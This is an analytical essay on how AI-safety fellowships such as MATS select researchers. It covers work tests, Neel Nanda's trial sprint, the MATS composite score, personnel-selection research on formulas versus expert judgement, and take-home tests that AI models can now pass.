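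Wen and colleagues report that the experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with it 69% of the time. The experts therefore had little consensus, and the consensus they had didn't help them.

The experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement, and Wen and colleagues had chosen difficult pairs. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and it got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4%) and 77% of the full set of 1,585. The model got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did, but that difference is too small to be sure that the model was better.

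Skill at predicting experimental results may come partly from knowing what others have tried. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when models had records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between their predicted rankings of new experiments and the actual rankings rose by 0.27. A newcomer may therefore predict badly more from lack of information than from poor judgement.

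Prediction tests are also too slow for choosing individuals. Someone who is right 60% of the time needs to answer about 194 questions to have an 80% chance of scoring detectably better than guessing. At nine minutes per question, the test would take about 29 hours.

A longer test can give applicants a problem and measure how well they choose experiments. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) created eight open-ended machine-learning problems with numerical scores and tested 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. One example problem, published but not used in the test, was to choose the best web pages for training a small model in nine languages.

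The experts described experiments in words, and an AI coding agent ran them and reported the results, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the scores. Each expert had up to 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn defined taste as efficiency, so someone who reaches the same score with half the computing time has twice the taste.

The experts' results varied widely. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts started by measuring how much the score changed between identical runs. If identical runs differ by half a point, a gain of 0.3 in a single run means little, so these experts ignored gains that small. People also typically changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it bundled several training runs together, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway.

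But the models were still efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did 2.3 times as well as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average. An applicant taking such a test unsupervised could therefore cheat by asking a model which experiment to run next.

*TasteVal* doesn't test much of what alignment mentors want. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, so it doesn't show whether someone can tell which problems are worth solving. Every problem also had a clear score, whereas an alignment researcher often has to decide what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They didn't try this with people. They also didn't check whether the experts who did well on the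 test had done better research elsewhere.

The full test would be far too expensive for a fellowship. The experts worked a median of 67 hours, and each attempt cost about $9,100 on average, mostly in pay. A shorter version might work, since the models' ranking after five hours of computing correlated at 0.94 with their final ranking. But those models ranged from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and each attempted most problems six times. Applicants would be much closer together in ability and would probably get only one attempt.

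Small experiments that applicants propose themselves would take fewer resources and would also partly test how well they choose problems. *rTaste* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents read a recent paper and proposed small experiments that could lead to a larger study. The researchers then ran the experiments. As a next step, they suggest giving agents and people a fixed budget to divide among their own ideas, with a chance to revise after the first results, but they don't have results from people yet.

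A fellowship could try this with applicants who have already interested a mentor. MATS had 519 such applicants in summer 2026, and running two experiments for each, at $5 an experiment, would cost about $5,200 in computing. Mentors would still have to judge whether the results mattered.

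## Coding tests, take-home tasks and trial research projects

Work tests give applicants part of the job to do, because someone who can propose a good experiment may still be unable to run it. Software can mark the shortest tests, which take a few hours, but the most realistic ones last for weeks and need an experienced researcher's time.

### More realism for more hours

A timed coding test consists of small, self-contained programming problems, such as writing a function that removes duplicate entries from a log. Marking 2,000 of these tests takes hardly more staff time than marking 20, and applicants can sometimes reuse a score. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes sending MATS mentors a CodeSignal score from an earlier job application to Anthropic. But research problems are rarely so small and self-contained, and CodeSignal scores were almost unrelated to MATS mentors' later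 ratings.

In a take-home engineering task, a candidate might have five hours to speed up a slow monitoring system with an unidentified fault. The candidate has to understand someone else's code and decide what to fix first, though the employer has set the goal.

In a self-chosen project, the engineer also has to find a question, such as whether a monitor reacts to a model's coding style, then get some sort of answer in 12 hours and explain how far to trust it. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether the question was worth asking.

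A trial period is long enough for things to go wrong. A candidate's results might look excellent for three days and then turn out to come from a bug. A mentor can see whether the candidate looked for the bug, and whether they then dropped the idea or spent another week defending it. Shorter tests can hardly measure this ability to change course, which is part of research taste.

| Work test | Applicant's time | Staff time | What it adds |
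|---|---|---|---|
| Timed coding | Usually an hour or two | Almost none | Basic programming |
| Take-home engineering task | 2 to 5 hours | Little if the result is a number, more if someone reads the code | Understanding an unfamiliar system, setting priorities |
| Self-chosen project | 12 to 20 hours | An expert reads each write-up | Choosing a question, designing experiments, explaining results |
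| Trial period | Several weeks | Support for everyone on trial, then expert grading | Changing course, working with other people |

More realism can make a score less reliable. A test with ten separate problems averages out bad luck, but someone whose only research idea fails after eight hours has nothing to average it with. If scores on any two tasks of the same kind correlate at ρ, the reliability of the total score on k tasks is

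kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If scores on different tasks correlate at 0.3, the score on one task has a reliability of 0.30 and the combined score on ten has a reliability of 0.81. A research project is probably more reliable than a single task, because it involves dozens of decisions and a good grader will give credit for a well-run project that fails. But one exciting result may make the grader think better of everything else in the write-up.

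### Neel Nanda's selection process

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses both a project of the applicant's choosing and a trial. The project is meant to take 12 hours, with a maximum of 20, not counting general study beforehand. Applicants can send existing work instead, but Nanda holds it to a higher standard.

A strong write-up states a hypothesis about a model, gives evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. Nanda values skill, scepticism, taste, truth-seeking and pragmatism. Pragmatism here means trying the obvious method first. MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes an approach that uses whatever tool suits the problem, including reading a model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes. An applicant would probably lose marks for spending ten hours training a sparse autoencoder when editing one sentence of the reasoning would have answered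 the question.

Nanda sets such a long task mainly to find the most promising people rather than those who look best on paper. Nanda thinks the task simulates research fairly realistically, but also calls the assessment "super noisy". Nanda wants the task to be worth doing even for people who don't get in, and some unsuccessful applicants have said they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career.

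About 32 applicants then enter a paid five-week online phase. For the first three weeks they work part time, reading papers and doing projects with other candidates that last a few days. They then spend two weeks working full time in pairs on a research sprint. The eight or so people with the best sprint projects continue to a 12-week in-person programme, where each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for 90 minutes a week.

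The latest round with a public timetable seems to be summer 2026, which kept the same stages and numbers. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists an application deadline of 23 December and a five-week phase from 2 February to 6 March. Decisions on the final places were due in mid-March, almost three months after the deadline, for a start on 1 June.

The sprint takes 32 people two full-time weeks, or about 2,560 hours of work, to fill eight places. At the $1,600 a week that MATS pays full-time fellows in its main programme, stipends for those two weeks would total about $102,000. Few mentors could justify that expense if the sprint's only purpose were selection.

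Candidates also benefit from Nanda's trial phase. Of those in the summer 2025 cohort who didn't continue past it, Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints, and five found other MATS mentors through taking part. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Nanda warns that some people find the competition very stressful.

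Working in pairs also makes individuals harder to judge. Nanda has about 16 projects to compare rather than 32, and a strong partner can make up for a weak one. Nanda could reduce this problem by having each person spend a week with each of two partners, but they would then have less time to recover from a bad start.

### Five newcomers out of eight

Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 were new to interpretability. By halfway through the programme, some of the five had already helped to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, and others had explored new ways to interpret models that reason at length. Nanda's four most recent cohorts at that point had included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. This is encouraging, because many of these people would have looked weak if judged by their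 interpretability papers.

The share of newcomers in a cohort doesn't measure the test's validity. To measure that, Nanda would have to compare applicants' scores with how well they did later, including applicants with lower scores. The share of newcomers among applicants also matters. If it was 80%, a cohort with five newcomers out of eight (63%) would mean that experienced applicants had better odds of being selected.

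The fellows' later success is hard to interpret too. Nanda says a supervisor's main role is to lend junior researchers their taste in research, so a fellow with mediocre judgement might still produce a good paper. Almost all recent fellows have been joint first author of a paper at a leading conference, so counting papers would barely separate the best fellows from the rest.

Outside researchers could grade the sprint projects of the 32 people in each five-week phase without seeing their applications, and Nanda could then check whether the original write-up scores predicted those grades. Four rounds would supply 128 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25 if everyone worked alone. Participants work in pairs, so the check would need more people. Range restriction would also weaken the correlation, since everyone in the phase had already written a strong application.

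### The take-home in the Anthropic and OpenAI megastream

The MATS megastream uses a five-hour engineering task, which suits the role. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* calls for someone who can "run a lot of experiments quickly", and the stream's researchers pitch the projects, so fellows have less need to come up with their own.

In summer 2026 the mentors reviewed about 600 applicants and sent the task to as many as 112, of whom 87 completed it. The six who received offers averaged 31.8 on the task, compared with 22.2 for the 80 whom the stream later rejected, so the score probably strongly influenced who received offers. Even so, at least one MATS stream ranked about 23 of those 80.

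The stream designed the task without using MATS's rubrics, so MATS used the task scores to check its own composite score. The correlation between the two scores was 0.05 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26). The composite was no better than guessing at identifying people who scored above the median on the task (AUC 0.44, interval 0.32 to 0.56).

Perhaps the two scores measure different things. Research skills make up half of the composite and soft skills 15%, while machine-learning and software engineering together make up only 28%. The rest is mathematics. The composite is also based on what applicants submit about themselves rather than on observed work, and someone can describe three years of engineering convincingly but still be slow with unfamiliar code.

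The software-engineering part of the composite should have predicted the task much better if the mix of skills were the whole explanation. Its correlation was 0.15, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.36, which is too imprecise to show whether it did. Applicants with higher mathematics scores tended to do worse on the task (AUC 0.34, interval 0.23 to 0.46). Mentors may have invited some people for their mathematics and others for their engineering, which would produce this pattern among those invited. The pattern could also be due to chance, because MATS tested seven predictors.

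The other possibility is that the 87 people were too alike for a correlation to show. They had all passed the first screen, reached stream review and impressed the megastream's mentors. MATS warns of "severe range restriction" but doesn't say how much narrower their composite scores were than everyone else's. If the spread was 40% as wide as among all Empirical applicants, the standard correction raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.11 and widens the interval to −0.40 to 0.56. Even that interval is too narrow, because other factors besides the composite helped decide who took the task.

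Both explanations are probably partly right, but data from 87 people isn't enough to tell how much each contributes. The stream could find out more by paying 60 randomly chosen applicants, including people with low composite scores, to take the task. A sample of that size would probably be large enough to detect a true correlation of 0.35 or higher among all applicants.

MATS calls this comparison its cleanest check against an outside measure, but that measure is also a selection test. A high correlation would have shown that the same people do well on both tests, but not that either test predicts how well someone does research.

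### What personnel research has found

Industrial psychologists have spent decades comparing people's results on selection tests with their later job performance. For years the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares these with the lower estimates that Sackett's team published in 2022. Except in the last column, each figure below is an average correlation with overall job performance, corrected for imprecise measures of performance and, where justified, for range restriction. The true correlation would be below the last column's figure in about a tenth of settings.

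| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone, with scored answers) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

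Work samples fell from first place to well below structured interviews. Newer data lowered some of the estimates, but often they fell because the correction for range restriction changed. Researchers can measure how much selection narrowed the scores only if they tested applicants before hiring, and in those studies the narrowing can be severe. In about 80% of studies, researchers instead tested people already in the job, whose employers had hired them on other grounds. These employees' scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores, but earlier summaries applied the large correction to them as well. Assuming that applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.43, but it should stay at 0.30 if the spreads are equal.

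Critics have replied that range restriction can matter even in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree, but say it matters only when the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer and the test correlates above 0.7 with whatever the employer used to choose them. They think few of the studies met both conditions. Alignment fellowships easily meet the first, so a fellowship that tests its own fellows shouldn't assume that range restriction has little effect on the results.

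A correlation of 0.33 is still useful when there are many applicants. A programme that took the top 8% on a work sample alone would select people about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If it used a structured interview instead, the figure would be nearly 0.8, and with an unstructured interview it would be about 0.35. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews that were closer to unstructured. Most lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Some mentors discussed research ideas, and others only offered to answer questions.

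Results vary widely around the averages. Structured interviews do best on average, but the low end of their range is below that of work samples, so a selector who mainly wants to avoid a useless test might choose a work sample. Some of this variation probably comes from how well employers design their tests.

Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and job knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level posts where people learn the skills after being hired. A philosophy graduate who has programmed for three months will do badly on a five-hour engineering task, and the score won't show how good they could be after a year. Selectors can allow for this, for instance by giving everyone a short tutorial on a new method and then testing how well they use it.

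Cognitive tests are easier to give to newcomers, but the evidence for them has weakened further. A later analysis of 113 studies from this century lowered their estimated correlation with job performance from 0.31 to 0.23. The 20-minute reasoning test that MATS now gives every applicant is roughly a test of this kind. Cognitive tests have traditionally predicted success in training better than success at work, so they might be more useful for selecting fellows, since a fellowship is partly training. But nobody had yet revised those older training figures to address the same range-restriction problem.

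None of these averages comes from alignment research, and most jobs have clearer goals than research does. The averages are a reason to expect a well-made work test to help somewhat, and to doubt claims that a particular test reliably identifies the best people.

### A small hiring round

The Centre for Effective Altruism published figures from a hiring round for software engineers. Of 85 applicants, 48 passed the initial application review. A screening interview, which the hiring team said was mostly a chance for candidates to ask questions, removed only three. Ten more dropped out before the trial task. Of the 35 who took it, eight passed.

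The charity had far too little data to test whether experience, degrees and famous employers predicted who would succeed. It found that they barely did, and became pessimistic about screening people by simple rules such as a minimum number of years of experience. But only seven applicants had worked at one of the largest technology companies, and the estimated effect of having done so ranged from cutting the odds of passing the trial by 91% to multiplying them by 21. A reader pointed out that a plain table of counts would have been more useful than a statistical model.

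The model for the trial task also included people whom the charity had rejected before they could take the task, so its results reflect both the task and the earlier screening. However, most of the selection after the first sift in this round happened at the trial task. It is unknown whether the people who passed became better engineers than those who failed would have become.

### Tests that AI models can pass

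Anthropic's performance engineers, who make its models train and run faster, have had to rewrite their take-home test repeatedly because Claude kept passing it. Hume describes the first version, from the winter of 2023–24, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated computer chip, and they could use AI tools. The simulator counted the clock cycles the program took, which made marking easy. The task was large enough that even strong candidates didn't finish everything.

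More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of the team. Hume considers it predictive, citing a top scorer who soon found a way around a fault that was delaying a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and their scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. These examples suggest that a good work test can make up for a short CV, though, as with Nanda's fellows, they cover only the people who got in.

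By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have done better to hand the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all candidates. Hume wrote a second version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle and relied more on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks.

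The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped after concluding, as most people do, that the chip's memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick, and after two hours it had matched the best human score, which was achieved with a lot of help from Claude.

Colleagues suggested banning AI from the two-hour test, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted candidates to work as they would in the job. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could alone. Hume objected that candidates spend about half of the time understanding the problem, and by then Claude is far ahead, so their best strategy might be to leave the work to Claude.

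Hume next tried a difficult problem from real work at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers had struggled with similar problems and its training data covered them. Hume therefore gave up on realism. The third version is a set of puzzles, similar to certain programming games, that candidates solve by writing very short programs with a tiny, odd set of instructions. It provides no debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether building their own is worth the time. Having several separate puzzles may make the scores more reliable.

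Early scores on the puzzles correlated well with the quality of candidates' past work, though Hume gives no figure. The correlation is reassuring for an employer but less useful to a fellowship choosing among people with no past work to check. A test helps such a fellowship most if it identifies good applicants whose records don't show their ability.

Hume tested the puzzles on Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the puzzles may not work for long. Elicit, which makes AI tools for searching and analysing research papers, describes the same "treadmill problem" in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*. It wrote a new take-home, which Opus 4.5 solved more or less at the first attempt. Elicit now sees reviewing AI-written code as an increasingly important skill to test.

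Making a task longer no longer ensures that a model can't do it. Hume wrote that human experts still beat the models when given unlimited time, but in *TasteVal* Claude Opus 5.5 has since chosen experiments more efficiently than experts did, on problems that took the experts days. A 12-hour project like Nanda's is therefore well within current models' abilities, at least once someone has chosen the problem.

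Nanda allows applicants to use AI and grades the result as a piece of research. This can still distinguish applicants if they differ in which problems they choose and which results they distrust, but it is harder to tell whether the write-up reflects the applicant's judgement or the AI's. A trial period could help, because a mentor can ask why someone dropped yesterday's experiment before they have had time to prepare a neat explanation. Nanda's five-week phase makes limited use of this, because candidates direct their own work, there is one mentor for more than 30 people, and the decision still rests largely on the finished project.

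## Mentors' judgement and structured scoring

Selectors must choose how to gather evidence about an applicant and how to combine it, and people often confuse the two choices. A mentor can gather evidence in a free conversation or by asking every applicant the same questions. The mentor can then combine it by forming an overall impression or by scoring each part and putting the scores into a formula.

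Mentors can gather information through fixed questions or free conversation, and in either case they can combine it by overall impression or by formula. For example, a mentor might ask 12 applicants the same five questions and then pick whoever seemed best. Another might chat freely with each applicant, then score their ideas and clarity and add up the scores. The structured interviews that do well in personnel research usually use both fixed questions and a formula.

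### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in a 1954 book that a formula usually predicts at least as well as an expert with the same information. A formula treats two people with the same scores identically, while an expert might forgive one applicant's weak coding score and hold it against the next. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. For example, an expert who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore a formula's prediction that they will go to the cinema tonight. But experts risk seeing too many such exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) returned to the argument in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, starting with parole decisions in Pennsylvania.

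*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combines 25 comparisons of predictions made by formulas and by experts. The experts had the same information as the formula, and often more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome. Its third column adjusts for the fact that a formula usually predicts slightly less well in a new group than in the group it was fitted to.

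| Outcome | Formula | Formula in a new group | Experts | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 2 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 6 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 3 |

A programme that took the top 8% would select people 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant if the correlation were 0.40, and 0.52 better if it were 0.28.

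The formulas can be simple. In five of the nine comparisons for job performance, the formula was an unweighted average, which has no weights to fit to noise. Pooling those five gives about 0.32 for the averages and 0.22 for the experts.

Kuncel and colleagues think the experts' main problem is inconsistency. They cite research in which a formula that imitates an expert predicts better than the expert, because it applies the expert's weights the same way every time. They also conclude that people are good at collecting information, and many of the formulas used people's ratings of interviews and exercises. Their results are therefore no reason to stop mentors from interviewing applicants.

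The evidence from settings closest to research is much weaker. The last row of the table covers faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and finishing a degree, and the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. In a 1964 study, faculty ratings of 38 graduate students correlated at 0.74 with their later achievement, compared with 0.54 for the formula. In a 1971 study of 23 students, the correlation was 0.19 for an admissions committee and 0.40 for a formula. These groups are too small to show whether research is an exception.

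Managers who overrule a formula can also make worse hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse workers on average. Service jobs are much more alike than research projects, so a mentor may have better reasons to depart from a score than these managers did.

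### The MATS composite score

Before summer 2026, MATS streams reviewed their own applicants, with some central review in the previous cohort. MATS then introduced a central formula for the Empirical track:

composite = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. T is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. A language model gives the grades, and the composite score runs from 0 to 4. The discount for experience in other fields multiplies R by 0.85 for experience adjacent to the streams' work and by 0.60 for distant experience.

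Suppose the software engineer from the earlier examples has done a little research in an adjacent area, and a physicist has done excellent research in a distant one:

| | Software engineer | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills after the discount | 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 | 4 × 0.60 = 2.4 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 | 1 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 4 |
| Technical execution | 2.6 | 1.9 |
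| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| Composite | 2.21 | 2.32 |

Both fall a little below 2.46, the average among Empirical applicants who reached the streams. Without the discount, the physicist would have 3.12.

MATS chose the weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* tested alternatives on 480 applicants and found that equal weights for the five attributes matched the streams' choices just as well (AUC 0.675, compared with 0.674 for MATS's weights). Weights fitted to those choices reached 0.710, but MATS tested them on the same applicants they were fitted to, so some of the gain is probably noise. The exact weights therefore make little difference to overall accuracy, but they can decide a close case. Equal weights would put the engineer ahead of the physicist, by 2.54 to 2.48.

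A formula makes only the final step consistent, and it can't correct the error if a language model misreads a CV. MATS doesn't seem to have published how often the model gives an application the same grades on a second run, or how closely its grades match a human reviewer's. MATS could test both with little effort on 100 old applications.

The language model also recommended whether applicants should advance in particular streams. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 recommendations with what the streams did:

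| Recommendation | Number | Share the stream ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 2.1% |
| Reject | 803 | 0.7% |

MATS emphasises that the model had recommended advancing in 97.7% of the cases where a stream ranked the applicant. This is less impressive given that the model recommended advancing in 91% of all cases. If its rejections had been random, they would have included about 23 of the 257 applicants whom streams ranked (counting an applicant once for each stream that ranked them). They included only six, so the model's recommendations contain some information, but mentors could see the recommendations and may have followed them.

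### How well the score matched mentors' choices

The composite predicted which Empirical applicants any stream would rank with an AUC of 0.82. This figure is inflated because MATS used the composite to decide which applications most mentors could see, and those mentors couldn't rank applicants whose applications they didn't see.

If the streams had picked their 147 names at random from the 791 Empirical applicants who reached them, high scorers would still have filled most of the places. Almost everyone in the top fifth by composite reached the streams, compared with 16% of the lowest fifth. Based on the shares for each fifth, the composite would have predicted this random draw with an AUC of about 0.7. The cut that decided who reached the streams therefore accounts for more than half of the difference between 0.5, the AUC of guessing, and 0.82.

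The AUC of 0.68 among applicants who reached the streams is a fairer test, though range restriction probably lowers it. Nobody can calculate the AUC for all applicants, because mentors never judged most of those MATS cut.

MATS recommends rejecting everyone whose composite is below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of those at the stream stage. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that this would not drop anyone with a real chance, but its table contradicts this. Streams ranked 19% of the applicants in the lowest tenth by composite, 7% in the second tenth, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. A cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table, or a quarter.

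Many of those 33 probably reached the streams by exception, since streams ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. MATS created the exceptions to catch people the composite had missed, but a hard floor would remove them along with everyone else below it.

### What different streams want

One score can't suit every stream, because mentors in different areas favor different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fitted a separate model of mentors' choices for each family of streams. In interpretability, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds that a stream's mentors would rank an applicant, and a similar rise in research skills slightly more than doubled them. In control and oversight, software engineering and soft skills each raised the odds by about 60%. Mathematics raised them by about 16%, although MATS's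 written summary calls that effect strongly negative. In streams that measure dangerous capabilities, better soft skills lowered the odds by about a third.

These figures are rough, because each family ranked only 41 to 60 people and the models left out about half the applicants for lack of complete scores. Still, the composite gives mathematics only 7% of the weight, so the physicist's greatest strength would count for little when MATS decides whether an interpretability mentor sees the application. MATS suggests showing mentors an extra score for their own family of streams, but that wouldn't help anyone the composite had already cut.

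MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the order in which 25 streams ranked their chosen applicants with the applicants' composite scores. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. MATS concludes that streams vary substantially in how closely they follow the score, and recommends talking to those with negative correlations.

However, 21 of the 25 lists had ten names or fewer. A stream that ranked five names at random would get a correlation of −0.6 or lower about one time in six. The 25 correlations have a standard deviation of 0.42, and chance alone would produce about 0.41, so there is almost no evidence that some streams' rankings match the composite more closely than others'. Weighting the streams by list length gives an average correlation of about 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.30. Once mentors have chosen their favourites,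 the composite is a weak predictor of whom they will rank first.

### Applicants admitted by exception

Some of the exceptions came from Nanda's five-week trial phase. MATS identified 23 of these trainees among its summer 2026 applicants. Streams ranked five of the nine who passed the composite cut (56%) and eight of the 14 who fell below it (57%), so passing the cut made no visible difference to a trainee's chances of being ranked.

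Nanda's own process could be responsible for the ranking of the eight, according to MATS's study of exceptions, and was mostly responsible, according to the summary in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* The trial phase ended on 6 March, and MATS planned its admissions decisions for mid-March to early April, so Nanda could have ranked the trainees after seeing five weeks of their work.

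If so, the result may show real insight that came from better information. Meehl compared experts and formulas that had the same evidence, but Nanda had seen projects succeed or fail, while the composite was based on what people had submitted about themselves. A formula that included grades for the sprint projects might have picked the same eight people.

Familiarity could also explain this. A mentor may prefer someone they have spent five weeks with, and other mentors may have trusted Nanda's opinion. More generally, according to MATS, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the others. But in the previous cohort, knowing whether an applicant had such a referee did not help predict mentors' ratings once central reviewers' scores were taken into account.

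The two processes also have different aims. Nanda looks for promise, whereas half of the composite depends on research skills, so someone could deserve a low composite and still be the person Nanda wants. Eight people are too few to tell how much each explanation contributes.

The 14 applicants who advanced because of top coding scores provide weaker evidence. Streams ranked five of them, when the average rate for that stage would predict 2.6, but a result of five or more would happen by chance about one time in ten.

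MATS also added 118 people whom the language model had recommended for particular streams other than Nanda's. Mentors ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants at that stage. Mentors had to review many extra applications to find these people, but the composite alone would have rejected all 13.

### The case for mentors

A mentor knows what the project needs. Suppose a mentor plans to study whether models hide their reasoning, and expects the first two ideas to fail. In an interview, the mentor points out a flaw in an experiment proposed by a philosophy graduate, who immediately drops it and suggests a better one. No application form would record this, and it may matter more to the project than any score on the form. The two would also work together for three months, so it matters whether they can disagree productively.

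Employers also rely on this kind of knowledge. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or publications. The MATS interviews don't show whether this judgement is correct.

In the same interviews, employers said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A half-hour conversation is even less likely to be enough.

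*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes how one fellow got into the autumn 2026 programme. The applicant had no machine-learning experience on their CV and thought their coding score was near the bottom. They applied to nine streams, and eight rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, gave them a 25-minute interview in which they presented a paper they had received the day before and discussed their research interests. The applicant thinks their essay was the main reason for the interview. OpenAI's mentors may have noticed something the other streams missed, wanted something different, or just happened to like the essay.

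To find out which, someone would need to know what each stream thought of the applicant and how the applicant did later, but selectors rarely record this. MATS has the streams' ranked lists, but its analysis doesn't cover why mentors chose that order or how sure they were. A mentor who remembers their good hunches and forgets their bad ones will come to trust their hunches, even if most were bad. Mentors also never see how the people they rejected would have done in their stream. Experts often disagree about research proposals, so one mentor's strong impression isn't good evidence that another would share it.

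MATS has been more systematic about choosing mentors. For winter 2024–25 it asked advisers to rate candidate mentors, recorded the ratings and applied cut-offs, according to *MATS Mentor Selection*. Mentors could use a similar method to choose fellows.

### A procedure that uses both

Kuncel and colleagues don't expect selectors to give up their own judgement. They suggest using a formula to reduce a large pool, letting experts make limited adjustments to its results, recording the reasons, and averaging several people's ratings. A stream with two mentors could put this into practice as follows:

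1. Before reading any applications, the mentors agree on three or four qualities, give each a weight, and describe what a 1, a 3 and a 5 would look like.
2. They give every applicant on the shortlist the same short task and the same opening questions. After that, they can follow up anything interesting.
3. Each mentor writes down scores straight after the interview, before talking to the other mentor and without seeing the composite or the language model's recommendation.
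4. They average the scores and discuss any large differences. They can revise their scores, but they keep the originals.
5. The averages produce a ranking. The mentors may move one person up, if they write down why and make a prediction that someone else can check.
6. At the end of the programme, a researcher who had no part in the choice grades the fellows' work and checks the prediction.

Suppose one place is left, and the engineer averages 3.7 and the graduate 3.4. The mentors want the graduate, who found a flaw in their planned experiment when asked a follow-up question. They record this reason and predict that, within the first month, the graduate will suggest a change to the experiment that both mentors adopt. They accept the graduate and later check the prediction to find out whether their reason was a good one.

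Mentors' written scores are more useful if they are recorded before the discussion, because a second opinion is most useful when it is independent. If one mentor's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of two independent sets has a reliability of 0.67, and a correlation of 0.30 with later performance would rise to about 0.35. If the more senior mentor speaks first and the other agrees, the stream gains nothing from the second mentor's scores.

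Mentors have to accept the procedure, because even a valid predictor won't improve decisions if the people making them dislike it, as Kuncel and colleagues point out. This version adds a few minutes to each interview and leaves the final choice with the mentors. It could also help fellows afterwards. The employers MATS interviewed wanted mentors to evaluate fellows on a standard form covering taste, speed, communication and independence, because ordinary academic references contain praise for everyone. Mentors could use the same form at selection and at the end of the fellowship.

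MATS could eventually use the records to check whether mentors' exceptions are any good, by comparing the people whom mentors moved up with the lowest-scoring fellows who got in without help. If the exceptions did better despite their lower scores, the mentors would have seen something that the scores didn't capture. The comparison would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. MATS has more than 40 streams, so one exception per stream in each round would provide enough people in two rounds.

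## Small grants to people without a record

A funder that can't tell which applicants will become good researchers can pay several of them to try, then decide whom to fund next. Suppose a physicist with no alignment research asks for six months' living costs to learn machine learning and run a small experiment. At first the funder has only a CV and a short proposal. Six months later it can read the code and the write-up, and ask why the physicist abandoned the first idea. The physicist also gets some training without first having to win a place with a mentor.

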